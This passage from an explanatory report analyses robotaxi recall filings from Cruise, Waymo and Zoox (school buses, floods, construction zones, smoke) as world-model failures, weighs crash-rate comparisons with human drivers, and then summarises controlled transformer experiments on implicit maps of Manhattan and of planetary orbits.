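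Cruise traced the fault to a software release issued ten weeks before the crash. The Oregon drones also crashed because of a recent update, so in both cases a newer software version made the world model worse in at least one respect. Two days after the crash, Cruise installed another release in all its cars and determined that the same situation would not cause another collision.

In Waymo's first case, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The truck was in the middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

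In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software may have mispredicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and does not follow in the truck's tracks. The pickup moved this way because it was facing backwards and its front wheels, now at the rear, were turned. Waymo doesn't explain what the software predicted instead. It may have expected the pickup to swing in behind the truck like an ordinary trailer, which would be a wrong shape or body. It may also have used too little of the pickup's recent movement, which would be discarded history. The filing is too brief to decide between these explanations, but either would count as a model simplification.

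As with the two drones in Arizona, the first collision did not prevent the second. Waymo's account does not show whether its staff knew about the first collision in time to warn other cars.

### A pole, chains and gates

An empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley at low speed while pulling over, damaging the car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions were all met.

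1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A planner needs such an estimate, because a car that refused to drive over a leaf or a plastic bag would hardly move. The pole is therefore the clearest example of a misweighted consequence. Such cases are often hard to distinguish from a wrong goal, but here the error was in the pole's score, and the same planner would presumably have avoided the pole if the score had been higher.

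The low score did no harm where a hard edge on the map or another object kept the car away from the pole. This makes the flaw hard to find in testing, because a car can pass thousands of poles safely even though the software scores them too low. Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The map had left something out, and there is no evidence that it was out of date.

The next recall covers more collisions, but the filing explains their cause in less detail. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates. Waymo later reported nine more, for a total of 16 in about two years, none with injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded.

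The word "or" makes it impossible to tell which kind of failure this was. If the sensors missed a thin chain, better predictions would not have helped. If the software detected the chain but treated it as harmless, the case would resemble the pole collision. The 16 collisions may well include some of each. Waymo wrote that its November 2024 software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, a more cautious claim than Cruise made about the bus. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December 2024, when Waymo was still installing that software across the fleet.

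### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the water then washed the car into Salado Creek, which the filing does not mention.

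Electrek (2026) took the accident as a sign that Waymo needed much better flood detection, and noted that it was one of two such incidents in the city within two weeks. But in the one incident that Waymo describes, the car detected the flooding and didn't respond correctly. The stated defect is that on faster roads the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The summary in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) doesn't mention that the car detected the water, so anyone who reads only that could easily conclude that the car had failed to detect it.

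Waymo doesn't explain why the fault affected only faster roads. One possible explanation is that stopping there is itself dangerous, because another driver may hit the car from behind. Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that the car can't get through the water, and treats that outcome as a stalled car, with a penalty of 10 points. The expected penalty for driving in is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. If the penalty for stopping is 1 point on a quiet street and 5 points on a fast road, the planner stops on the street but drives into the water on the fast road. If the penalty for getting stuck in a flood is 100 points, the expected penalty for driving in rises to 30 points and the planner stops on both.

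These numbers are invented, but they show how a car could detect a flood, estimate the risk correctly and still drive in. Reading the case as a misweighted consequence fits the filing best, because software that labels water "potentially untraversable" already allows for the possibility that the car won't get through. But the model may have left out the possibility of a current strong enough to carry a car away. The software may also have treated the flood as a large puddle, for which slowing down is a sensible response. Or the car may have detected the water too late to stop, although "proceeded at reduced speed" sounds more like a choice.

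On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operating domain (the roads, places, weather and tasks in which a system is approved to work). It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This reduces the number of floods the cars encounter, but nothing in the filing indicates that they would respond any better to a flood.

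The interim remedy also depends on predicting where and when roads will flood. That prediction failed in Atlanta on 20 May, when a Waymo car reached a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash flood alerts that Waymo monitors (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that one car had to be recovered and "a handful" of others were held up for a time.

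One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times that day. It first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. Later it entered a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water while other cars were getting through more easily in the next lane. Pulling into the car park is another example of a fallback action based on a faulty world model, since pulling over only helps if the place is safe. Unlike the car in San Antonio, this one did not slow down when it entered the flooded road, so it may not have detected the water at all. A passenger's account isn't enough to confirm this, but it suggests that fixing only how the car responds to detected water might not be enough.

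Weather controls also do nothing about floods with other causes. When the AJC asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, Waymo did not answer.

In its 11 May reply to the filing, NHTSA required Waymo to send an amended report describing the final remedy, but did not ask about the empty entry for the cause. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on additional software safeguards (*Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*), but it does not appear to have published a final remedy since. Waymo did describe new software for its construction-zone recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*.

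In November 2026 Waymo was still handling floods partly by suspending service. On 18 November it stopped operating in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Several of its cars had already caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*). On 22 November San Francisco's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service in the city from the next day, ahead of another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

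*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that did stop for water on the morning of 18 November. It stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo may have changed how its cars respond to floods since April, but the defect concerned faster roads, so the old software might also have stopped on a city street like Oak Street.

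### Smoke at a fire

Zoox's car was also empty when it reached heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, in Las Vegas according to Quartz (2026). Nobody had put out traffic cones, and the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it back out, and the emergency crew closed two of the three lanes with cones.

Zoox recalled its cars because their software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, which narrowed their operating domain much as Waymo had done. It promised new software in the first version of the report, dated 8 July, and released it a week later. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but the head of NHTSA had recently spoken of a "clear pattern" of driverless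 cars getting in the way of emergency crews (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

Zoox described the new software as an improvement to an existing ability to detect smoke, so smoke was probably not missing from the model entirely. The sensors may have failed to pick it up, or the software may have failed to recognise it; it's unclear from the filing which happened. But a car can slow down for smoke without recognising it, as long as it detects that it can't see the road ahead and allows for something being there. If Zoox's sensors could have detected that the view was blocked, the model was missing the possibility that something was hidden there.

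### Recognised but misjudged

In four of the six cases, the software had apparently recognised the object and then misjudged what it would do (the bus and the pickup) or the consequences of driving into it (the pole and the flood). The smoke case doesn't fit this pattern, and the chains and gates may or may not. If the pattern is typical, better sensors would prevent fewer of these failures than better predictions would.

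Another Zoox recall followed a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. A car was edging out of a driveway, and a Zoox vehicle travelling at more than 40 mph predicted that it would pull out. The car stopped instead, and the two collided. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction". A less confident planner, one that gave the car a 60% chance of pulling out and a 40% chance of stopping, would have had good reason to slow down and prepare for both. Zoox kept its driverless cars off roads faster than 40 mph until it had new software, about a week later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo's school-bus recall, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early.

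Other filings count against the pattern or mix several faults. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fell beside it. The vehicle then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its software could stop detecting a person lying right next to a stopped or very slow vehicle. The Cruise dragging accident was similar, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of November 2023, filed after it, covered 950 units. In both cases the software lost track of someone close to the car, so the fault lay in detection or memory rather than in misjudging how the person would behave.

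Zoox gave its fullest explanation in December 2025, after its vehicles had unnecessarily crossed lane lines 62 times near intersections. The causes listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) include double-parked vehicles that the software mislabelled, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The mislabelling is a recognition error, and the other causes may have little to do with the world model. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise gave a similarly mixed explanation for unexpected braking, attributing it to either reduced sensor precision when another road user follows very closely or a wrong response to a supposed risk ahead.

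The filings may also make the pattern look stronger than it is. Engineers have more evidence when the software recognised an object than when it missed one, because the logs then contain a prediction they can compare with what happened. Companies may also find it less embarrassing to report that a car mispredicted an unusual vehicle than that it failed to detect one.

The fault behind a November 2026 recall falls between recognition and prediction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The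 software had recognised the officer but apparently dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight, so this seems to be a case of discarded history. Cruise's software made the opposite mistake with the bus, so storing more history would not be enough to prevent both collisions. The software also has to judge how long an old observation stays reliable and whether anything still in view contradicts it.

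## Whether the software repairs held, and how often robotaxis crash

Waymo has twice had to return to a problem it had reported as repaired. One repair was meant to stop its cars from driving past school buses, and the other was meant to keep them out of construction zones on freeways, but in both cases the cars made similar mistakes again within months. Even so, Waymo's figures show its cars having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

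### A changed prediction about school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a small stop sign on the side of the bus) is extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus, according to Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025). The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October and gave media reports as the reason in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

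Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, number 25E084, which NHTSA published in December. Its cars are programmed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses, and for some time this did not cause them to pass stopped school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

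This case meets the test for a model simplification about as clearly as a company's own account can show. The cars began to pass school buses after their predictions changed, while the rule about not holding up buses stayed the same. A bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children and is not about to leave, and the cars' cameras can see the arm and the lights. An update introduced the fault, as with the Oregon drones and Cruise's bus crash.

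In the first incident Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and installed a repair in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

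The repair made the software prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo doesn't mention correcting the predictions, so the software may still sometimes predict that the car is blocking the bus, but the car should no longer move in response. The repair is sensible because it works even when the prediction is wrong, but it only helps when a car would otherwise pass a bus for this reason. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo didn't describe.

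### School-bus incidents after the repair

By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo refused because it believed its recent changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

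School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports the district's lawyer's complaint that five violations had happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November. These may not show that the repair failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some cars ran the old software for up to 12 more days. But by mid-January the district's total had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News, and at least one of the new violations happened well after every car had the repair.

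That incident took place on 12 January 2026, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It then sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one just behind it.

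The car asked for help because its software was uncertain about what it had detected, and nothing in this account suggests the software had registered that the car was blocking the bus. Uncertainty was a good reason to ask, but the answer was wrong. As with the altitude reading in Oregon, one bad input was enough to cause the wrong action. A car that checked the answer against its own detection of the flashing lights might have asked again, but the NTSB hasn't published what the software had detected.

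On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an investigation into whether a recall's repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA will try to determine what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

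The word "most" is hard to interpret, partly because the two periods differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next twelve, two thirds of them would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to about 1.7. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the total number of incidents is confidential.

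NHTSA also counts more kinds of behaviour than Waymo's filing describes. It asked the company about any car that passed a school bus while the stop arm was out, or while the bus was preparing to load or unload. The recall concerned only cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then set off too early. Some of the later incidents may therefore be unrelated to the fault that Waymo repaired.

Waymo's reply is also hard to assess, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. The incident of 22 September led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. If the reply is accurate, it suggests that citations continued until about March, four months after the repair, and that a later change may have helped more than the repair did.

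Press figures for this case need care. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, describes the 2,895 cars as nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, but they are about 65% of the 4,488 vehicles that Waymo recalled two weeks later. Reports in November 2026 still gave a year-old figure of 19 for Austin's total. NHTSA's own summary lists eight citations from Austin, presumably because not every incident led to one.

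### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in 2025, first around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In spring 2026, 13 of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The dates up to June in this table come from Waymo's recall filing 26E035, as amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
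| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway rides resume from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes marked with cones |
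| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, number 26E086 |

Waymo had already tried one remedy before the seven cars entered the lanes in May. After the Phoenix incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's copy of the filing. Those incidents involved signs at the ramps of planned construction zones. In May the cars were already on the freeway and entered the closed lanes from the next lane by driving between cones, so better information about closed ramps may not have helped.

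According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second fault would be a misweighted consequence. For example, a car might leave its lane to avoid a vehicle drifting towards it, and treat the gap between two cones as free space. Waymo doesn't specify the hazards or how many of the cars had each fault.

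In the first version of the form, which NHTSA also published, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and new operating procedures. According to the more specific July version, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its checks for planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. All 3,871 affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

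The October and November incidents show that this wasn't enough. Rivers reports that none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that the three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. The recall notice it quotes again mentions both failing to recognise closed lanes and failing to avoid them.

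California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, based its ban partly on three Waymo cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The dates suggest that this was a separate event from the one involving the three cars described above, in which case the Burlingame cars probably belong to the earlier eight.

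The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles running a traffic break on Highway 280. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time but naturally staying behind the police car. Waymo's June software had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen anywhere, so that improvement may not have applied.

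The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety. A DMV spokesperson said the latest entries followed restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. By the time the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

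The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles and still has no final remedy. For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways, much as it kept them away from likely floods after the San Antonio accident. The recall covers both Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the newer one evidently didn't solve the problem. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, so the increase from 3,871 vehicles doesn't accurately measure the fleet's growth.

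### Police hand signals

On the same day, Waymo filed the recall over the car that lost sight of a police officer directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the company finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before the filing. It is too early to tell whether this repair will hold.

The case described is narrow, and Hogan lists related situations that might still cause trouble. Someone other than a police officer may wave cars through a red light, or an officer may direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The traffic break on Highway 280 is a related problem because the police were also temporarily overriding the normal rules of the road. A repair that makes the car store an officer's signal for longer would not help it interpret a police car weaving across six lanes.

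### Narrow repairs or wider exposure

One plausible explanation for the repeated failures is that Waymo repaired the cases it described but not similar ones. The change from failures at closed ramps in April to failures at gaps between cones in May fits this explanation. So does the school-bus incident in January, when the car stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer.

The other explanation is that the repairs worked fairly well but the cars encountered many more buses and closures. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over school buses in 2025 and 4,488 over closed lanes a year later. If the fleet grew in roughly the same proportion, and each car drove as far as before, an unchanged failure rate would produce about 46% more incidents. Freeway driving was also new, so its early months were likely to reveal problems that testing had missed. Both explanations can be true, but fleet growth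 is no excuse for a repair that should have cut the failure rate to almost zero.

The most useful missing figure is the number of closures the cars encountered. Suppose they encountered 1,000 in spring and entered 13, a failure rate of 1.3%. If they encountered 5,000 in autumn and entered 11, the rate fell to 0.22%, and the June repair prevented about five in six failures. If they encountered only 800 in autumn, the same 11 entries give a rate of about 1.4%, and the repair achieved nothing. For school buses, the equivalent figure is the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, with violations defined the same way before and after the repair.

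Waymo's repaired cars would also need to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000. A car that fails at one closure in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of doing that. The closures would have to be largely different, because repeated trips past the same cones would mostly test the same scene.

Replaying the recorded scenes could show why a repair fell short, which rates alone can't. Waymo could run the 13 spring incidents through its June software, with small changes to the position of the cones and the traffic, and do the same with the 11 autumn incidents. If the software handled the spring scenes and their variations but failed in the autumn ones, the repair was too narrow. If it failed when a cone moved by a metre, the repair didn't work even for the cases it was written for. Because a replay holds the scene fixed,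 growth in the fleet can't affect the result. Uber ran a simpler test of this kind after the Tempe crash.

### How Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than its record around buses and construction zones, which are a small part of driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, is by a team at Waymo and covers all the miles its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025.

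The study took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, divided them by the miles driven, and compared the result with crash rates for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Matching matters because city streets have more crashes per mile than country roads. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common.

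Waymo's more recent claims are similar. Wessling reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, it claimed a twelvefold reduction (about 92%) in injury crashes involving pedestrians. By November 2026, according to Potter, it was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo supplies the mileage, and its own staff do the analysis. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. But that estimate would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. If the true human rate of injury crashes were 30% lower than estimated, an 82% reduction would shrink to 74%.

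The figures are much less informative about deaths. US roads have had roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years, so average drivers would cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles, and a record without deaths over that distance would prove little. The figures are also of little use for judging freeway safety, because the peer-reviewed data come mostly from city streets and end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. They can't show, for example, that a car is safe around construction crews on Route 101.

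Koopman, who criticised Cruise's taxi, also argues with Widen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a safe driverless car must respect legal and ethical limits as well as have a low overall risk. On this view, fewer crashes at intersections can't make up for passing a school bus while children are boarding. That seems right as a rule for deciding what to repair, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep the cars off the road if human drivers would injure more people.

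### One mistake in thousands of cars

A fleet can repeat a serious mistake without any effect on its crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026. Even a flaw that did cause crashes might only slightly change how the fleet compares with human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 18, or 82% fewer. If a new flaw caused five more, Waymo's cars would still have 77% fewer than human drivers.

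Software and people also make mistakes in different patterns. Waymo's cars avoid many common causes of human crashes, such as drinking and phone use. But machines running identical software tend to make the same mistake, as the two Amazon drones in Oregon did, while human drivers usually make mistakes independently.

If 4,000 human drivers each meet a new kind of road closure, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it, about four will drive in, and the chance that more than ten do is less than 1%. If all 4,000 cars instead run the same software, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it misreads this kind of closure, the average is still four, but there is a 99.9% chance that no car drives in and a 0.1% chance that all 4,000 do. Real cars would vary more than this, because each approaches from a different angle and in different traffic.

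Waymo's spring incidents show some of this clustering. All 13 happened on just three days, with five on one day and seven on another. They therefore provide less evidence than 13 independent failures would, and a yearly average would hide how many cars were at risk at once.

Five human drivers in Austin also passed the bus on 12 January, so the robotaxi was hardly unusual, and Waymo had reason to consider human violation rates when it assessed the risk. But unlike a fine, which corrects at most one driver, a good software repair corrects every car within days. Updates can also spread faults, and the August 2025 release introduced a new one to most of the fleet in about a month.

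Staff who notice the first failure may be able to prevent the next, as with the second drone in Arizona. Waymo's filing doesn't give the times of the seven entries on 18 May, so we can't tell whether staff had enough time after the first to prevent the rest.

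## Controlled experiments with foundation-model agents

In a controlled experiment, a researcher changes one small detail of a scene and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should. This is the main way to test for a world model in a network that has no separate component to inspect. Waymo's records can't show how its cars would have responded to such a change. If someone moves a mug 20 centimetres to the left, a robot that represents the mug's position will reach 20 centimetres further left, while one that has only memorised a movement will close its gripper on the empty spot.

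A wrong response doesn't prove that the robot's world model is too coarse. The camera may have had a poor view of the mug, the robot may have had too little practice at reaching left, or it may have located the mug correctly and then chosen a bad movement. The clearest experiments therefore use small networks trained for one task in a world the researchers know exactly. These experiments are good at revealing how a network can fail, but not how often commercial agents fail in the same way.

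### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks learned only to predict the next turn and never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections.

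By ordinary measures, the network trained on shortest routes did very well. It produced a valid route for 99% of new pairs of start and destination, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But valid moves are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full.

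The researchers therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same onward routes after both. The shortest-route network scored 10% on this test, and a larger network trained on random walks through the streets scored 50%.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the second network's routes. The map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. They then took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the flaws in the network's map.

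The most practical test introduced detours. At some turns, the experimenters replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
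| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the experimenters replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Journeys in the shortest-route data average about 41 tokens (the units of text a network processes), nearly all of them turns, so only about a third of journeys would contain a replacement. Almost every journey with a replaced turn must therefore have failed.

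Too little training on detours could explain much of this. A network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random wandering consists largely of such turns. The network trained on random wandering also had about 17 times as many parameters and 39 times as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes. Even so, a planner with an explicit street map would need no training on detours, because it could search for a new route from wherever it was.

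Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on synthetic games continued almost perfectly. Expert data may be a poor source for a world model, because experts rarely get into the situations that beginners have to recover from.

### A good map and a lost taxi

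In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on random wandering. They concluded that the network contained a highly accurate map of Manhattan and that its errors came from losing track of the taxi's position.

The researchers first looked for a pattern of activity in the network for each intersection. From these patterns they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then tested whether the network used the patterns by overwriting the taxi's position with an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial. The evidence for the streets between intersections is weaker. When the researchers supplied an intersection and a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew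 most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%.

The network loses track of the taxi's position because it stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The angle between an intersection's pattern and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, which means a signal for one also registers on the other at about two thirds of its strength (cos 48° = 0.67). If the true signal is weak, a little noise can make the wrong intersection's signal stronger, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

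Most of these position errors do no harm, because the network represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly. It also uses its earlier position estimates to help recover its position. But 8.5% of journeys in the ordinary test included an illegal turn, and the share rose to 25.6% when the experimenters repeatedly forced the turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. Removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability the network assigned to illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

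Beckmann and colleagues also reran the test of whether two routes to the same place allow the same onward routes. The network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. The network's errors came later, on the way to a distant destination. In the ordinary test, the start and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, while training journeys started 9 moves from their goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already adjusted for this by testing only journeys that required planning no further ahead than the network had practised.

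This reply changes the explanation of the failure more than it improves the outcome. A robot with a perfect map can still hit a wall if its estimate of its location is wrong. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity failed in a similar way because its estimate of its own speed was wrong.

The reply is also less relevant to the more dramatic result, in which a network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. That network was trained on shortest routes, and finding a faithful map in the network trained on wandering routes doesn't show that the shortest-route network had one. Changes to training seem to help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks on shortest routes to predict several turns ahead, with an added constraint that ties their internal states to later ones. This made them more robust when 1% of turns were detours,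 the mildest level in the original experiment.

### Orbits without gravity

A network's model can also work well for one task and be useless for a closely related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity or something closer to Kepler's earlier description of orbits as ellipses, which predicts positions well but gives no forces.

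The researchers gave the network a small number of correct forces and trained it to predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance between planet and sun. As a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same program recovered Newton's law all five times, so the data were sufficient.

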